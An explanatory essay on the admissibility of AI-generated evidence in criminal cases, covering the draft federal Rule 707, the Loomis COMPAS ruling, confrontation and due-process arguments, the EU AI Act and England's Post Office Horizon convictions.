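Suppose police load the contents of a driver's phone into an AI tool, which picks out one contact as his likely supplier. If prosecutors in a federal trial want an analyst to testify to this, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies. Before allowing the testimony, the judge must find it more likely than not that the analyst's opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

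Prosecutors could instead call the officer who ran the tool. The officer reads out the result without claiming any expertise, so Rule 702 may not apply. Prosecutors then have to show that the printout is authentic, which takes much less proof. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of face recognition results from a witness who merely "pressed the button". Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts these rules.

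The committee responded by drafting a new Rule 707, which was released for public comment in August 2025. The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*. The draft applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if a human witness offering the same conclusion would have had to meet them, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

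Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, 3 supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was far too broad. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the draft would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Others feared that it would let lawyers avoid calling an expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, the law professor who wrote *Machine Testimony*, replied that "the status quo already allows this".

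In May 2026 the committee considered three redrafts and preferred the middle one.

| | 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | Machine-generated evidence | The product of AI, as a 2020 statute defines it |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that courts accept without proof, such as map distances |
| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required to show reliability, with exceptions for other convincing proof |
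| Notice to the other side | Discussed only in the explanatory note | Required, early enough for a fair chance to respond |

Under the note to the redraft, judges should usually consider whether anyone has validated the tool in circumstances like those of the case, what records it keeps, and whether independent evaluators and the other side can get access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result. The judge could still admit it if an expert showed how the developers trained the system and that validation studies found a low error rate.

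An expert who satisfies the judge before trial would not have to testify before the jury, so the driver's lawyer might be able to question only the officer who pressed the button. The note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that a machine is reliable, but a warning is a poor replacement for questioning someone who understands the machine. The strictest redraft would also have required an expert at trial.

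The committee decided not to publish the redraft for a second round of comments, because it wanted to hear from technology experts and practising lawyers first. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) dates that meeting to 15 October 2026. The committee does not appear to have announced a decision since then. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project. Even before the October meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years away.

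### The Justice Department and the federal defenders

The Justice Department opposed the 2025 text in a letter, and Nicole Owens, who runs the federal defender service in Idaho, testified in support of it. Both the letter and the testimony are in the agenda book that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) used in May.

They disagree first about whether there is a problem. The department says it has seen only a handful of anecdotal cases and calls the draft largely "a technology-centered solution in search of a problem". Owens answers that officers and case agents already present such output at trials, and that judges often rule on it without a written opinion. That is plausible, but the lack of written opinions makes the claim hard to check. A survey could settle the question. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, has already asked federal trial judges about deepfakes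 (convincing fake recordings made with AI), and only 15 of the 931 who replied had faced a challenge to one. Nobody seems to have asked them how often they admit AI analysis without an expert.

The two sides disagree less about phone evidence than their letters suggest. The department notes that every federal appeals court to consider the question has let an ordinary witness present a plain copy of a phone's contents. Owens told the May meeting that a plain copy may not need an expert, but that an AI tool's conclusions about patterns and relationships should face more scrutiny. The department writes that the government already typically uses an expert to present analysis of phone data. If so, the rule would add little to the government's burden in cases like the driver's.

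The department also warns about expense, since few litigants can afford to hire an expert as a precaution. But somebody has to pay for checking the tool either way. The rule requires the side that offers the result, usually the prosecution in criminal cases, to support it, instead of leaving the accused to find an expert to attack it.

The rule could also hurt poor defendants who want to use AI evidence themselves. In a 2024 murder case in King County, Washington, the judge excluded a phone video the defence had sharpened with AI software. That defendant had an expert, but many would not. Courts could pay for one. Roth also wants a good-cause exception to the notice requirement, because defendants may not know before trial that they will need an expert.

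The department also objects that repeated challenges are unfair to litigants who use the same tools again and again. A crime laboratory that successfully defends a tool in one case can still face a challenge from the next defendant, whereas if it loses once, every later defendant will cite the ruling. This imbalance is real, but it also lets one lawyer's discovery help later defendants.

The department has a stronger argument when it says that a laboratory must validate software with its own staff, instruments and samples. A program that works well at a university may perform badly in a police laboratory. But the letter goes too far in calling independent validation "meaningless". A programming mistake can produce wrong results in every laboratory, and a laboratory that has chosen and paid for a program has little reason to look hard for such mistakes. Courts could ask for both kinds of test.

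### Decisions that Rule 707 would not reach

Even if Rule 707 takes effect, it will not help most defendants. Under Rule 1101, the Federal Rules of Evidence (apart from those on privilege) do not apply to grand juries, arrest and search warrants, preliminary hearings, bail or sentencing. They also do not bind state courts, which handle most criminal cases, although many states copy the federal rules.

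A judge could therefore find probable cause from the AI-drafted report in the driver's case and set bail using a risk score without applying Rule 707 to either. The driver could then plead guilty, as nearly 98% of people sentenced in federal courts do. The rule also wouldn't cover a face-recognition match that police used only as a lead, because prosecutors would present the eyewitness's testimony to the jury instead.

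The rule could still affect some pleas indirectly. Lawyers bargain based on what they expect at trial, so a prosecutor who would need an expert to use the phone analysis might offer a better deal or drop that evidence. But the driver's lawyer would have to know about the analysis during the negotiation, and the redraft doesn't require notice before a plea, only before the evidence is offered.

### State v. Loomis

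The leading case on secret risk scores concerns sentencing, one of the stages that Rule 1101 exempts from the rules of evidence. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included a high-risk COMPAS score. The judge cited the score in ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

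In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's arguments that he could not test the risk score's accuracy, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. The court reasoned that he could check his criminal record and his own answers to the questionnaire.

The court limited how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. The presentence report must include warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores are based on groups, that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

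These warnings cost the state almost nothing, and they do not require anyone to check the score. A judge who reads them still does not know how reliable the score is, or whether it is too high or too low for the person in court. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. The company that made COMPAS had asked to file a brief, and the court had refused.

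A reasonable defence of the ruling is that, without the score, the judge might have relied on a probation officer's private impression of Loomis, which would have been at least as hard to examine. But Wisconsin could have chosen a score with a public formula. Being able to check an answer is of limited use to someone who doesn't know how much it counts, as Glenn Rodríguez found with question 19.

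### Constitutional arguments for access

Defendants who want the code, data or validation studies behind a tool have two main constitutional arguments. The first is due process, the guarantee of fair procedures before the state takes away someone's liberty. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had relied on a confidential part of a presentence report that the defence had not seen. The Wisconsin court said *Gardner* was different because neither side nor the judge had seen the COMPAS formula. That reasoning seems backwards, since it makes a defendant's claim weaker when the judge knows less.

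Schoolteachers have had more success with a similar argument. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers go to trial to challenge the school district's ability to end their contracts based on secret software scores they could not verify. The district settled. A person's interest in staying out of prison is at least as strong as an interest in keeping a job, but courts have traditionally let sentencing judges consider almost any information.

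The second argument rests on the Sixth Amendment right to confront witnesses. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not have a forensic expert support their own opinion by passing on an absent analyst's statements, if those statements were made as evidence for the prosecution. Furman reports that most lower courts now read the decision as also forbidding experts to rely on such statements without repeating them. An expert who merely passes on a program's conclusion looks much like the expert in *Smith*.

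Courts have mostly refused to take this further step, because a program is not a person who can take an oath. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court held that the source code of the DNA program TrueAllele was not a witness, and that questioning its creator at trial was enough. Even if courts took this step, it would help few defendants, since courts generally do not apply the confrontation right at bail hearings or sentencing. The right also does not clearly entitle defendants to documents before trial.

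For now, ordinary disclosure rules are more useful to defendants than the argument that software is a witness. New Jersey courts gave the defence access to code and search records in Pickett and Arteaga without adopting that argument.

### Testing, experts and simpler models

A bill that Representative Mark Takano introduced in 2019, 2021 and 2024 would go further by stopping companies from citing trade secrets to withhold evidence from defendants in federal criminal cases. It would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for forensic software and run a testing programme. None of the three versions passed.

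Shared testing is attractive because it costs little per case. If a thorough independent test of a DNA program cost $1 million, that would be less than $5 for each of the 220,000 cases in which STRmix had been used by 2020. A defendant who hired an expert for $10,000 would pay over 2,000 times as much, and the expert might find nothing that the shared test had missed. The state or the manufacturer could pay for the test, and a lawyer with only 52 minutes per client could still read the summary.

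A test loses value when the company updates its product, so somebody would have to repeat it. One question in the redraft of Rule 707 is whether independent evaluators have "meaningfully available research licenses", which are permissions to use a product for study. A licence that let the company veto publication would be a weak check. Defence offices and university researchers would need to be able to run their own samples and publish the results.

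Shared testing cannot show whether staff entered the right data in one defendant's case, so the defence may need its own expert to check. In federal cases, the Criminal Justice Act lets lawyers for poor defendants ask a judge privately for money to hire one, so that prosecutors do not learn their strategy. Another judge must approve spending above a set limit. California's county-paid defence lawyers seldom ask even for investigators, which suggests that a right to apply isn't enough. With its own standing budget for experts, a defence office would not have to persuade a judge each time, and one expert on its staff could advise on many cases.

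Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, would avoid much of this checking by allowing only interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow, wherever they work well enough. In a 2019 article she gives a rule that predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS.

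A secret formula for risk scores is hard to defend. It would have to predict much better than an open one to justify the burden it puts on defendants, and the known tools all predict only moderately well. The driver's lawyer could apply Rudin's rule in seconds and see which fact mattered. The rule would still treat a false arrest as a crime. It also treats young men more harshly, which a court might not accept, but everyone could see these problems and object to them.

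The proposal does not work well for speech recognition, face recognition or language models, where simple models perform much worse. With these tools, courts have to rely on measured error rates and on the original recording or photograph.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU puts most duties on the companies that make AI systems and the authorities that use them. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that help humans assess a suspect's involvement in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already link the suspect to it. A score based partly on a real criminal record would probably be legal.

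Such a score would instead count as high-risk, as would tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence or help judges research and apply the law. Makers of high-risk systems must test them, document how they work, use suitable data and build in automatic logs. Before using such a system, public authorities must assess its effect on people's rights, and they must assign trained staff to oversee it. Someone facing a decision that relied on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the part the system played.

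The Act also bars police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a face recognition match from recorded footage. At least two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt police from this. Two officers comparing the same similar-looking faces could still make the same mistake.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses like these until December 2027 at the latest. Under the original text, systems that public authorities already use have until August 2030 to comply.

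On paper, this is the best arrangement for an accused person without money, because the checking happens before any arrest and the makers and police pay for it. But for most criminal-justice uses, the maker assesses its own product, and police register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see, so a defence lawyer may be unable to find out whether a tool is registered. The Act also leaves the rules on what evidence a court may admit to national law. A tool that only drafts police reports probably falls outside the high-risk list, although such a report might be all the judge sees at the driver's bail hearing.

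### Computers that English courts presume reliable

Under English law, the prosecution must prove that a computer was reliable only if the accused first produces evidence that it may not have been. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it was a burden in routine cases, and courts returned to an older presumption that machines work correctly.

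From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, which sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases based on its figures. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010. Her lawyers had asked for more of Horizon's records before the trial but had not received them.

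The presumption was only one cause of the convictions. The Post Office withheld evidence of faults that it had a duty to disclose, and many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, often to avoid prison. But the presumption required the accused to show that the system might be faulty, when its error records belonged to the Post Office.

Only a civil case exposed the faults. In 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. The 555 claimants settled for £57.75 million, of which about £46 million went on legal and funding costs. No individual defendant could have paid for such litigation. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute.

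Horizon was ordinary software, which is a problem for the American proposals. In its letter, the Justice Department lists accounting software among the systems whose output should need no expert, because companies rely on it every day. The Post Office relied on Horizon in the same way. The 2025 text of Rule 707 might have covered such output, but the redraft is limited to AI and probably would not.

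In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested exempting material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs, from any change, so that prosecutors would not have to prove that every phone worked. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists had proposed a two-stage procedure. The side relying on a computer would first disclose its known faults, security problems and audit results. If the disclosure raised doubts, that side would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence.

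The first stage would take little extra work, because a competent operator keeps such records anyway. It would have given Misra's lawyers the material they requested. It would also work for risk scores and face recognition, if courts applied it at bail hearings as well as at trial.

The rules would need one more change for language models, because a model that invents an admission may be working as designed. Horizon's false shortfalls came from faults that an engineer could trace, but proof that a language model was "working properly" would not show that the driver had said anything. The party relying on the model's text would have to disclose how often the tool invents or misattributes statements in recordings like the one in the case, and then play the recording.
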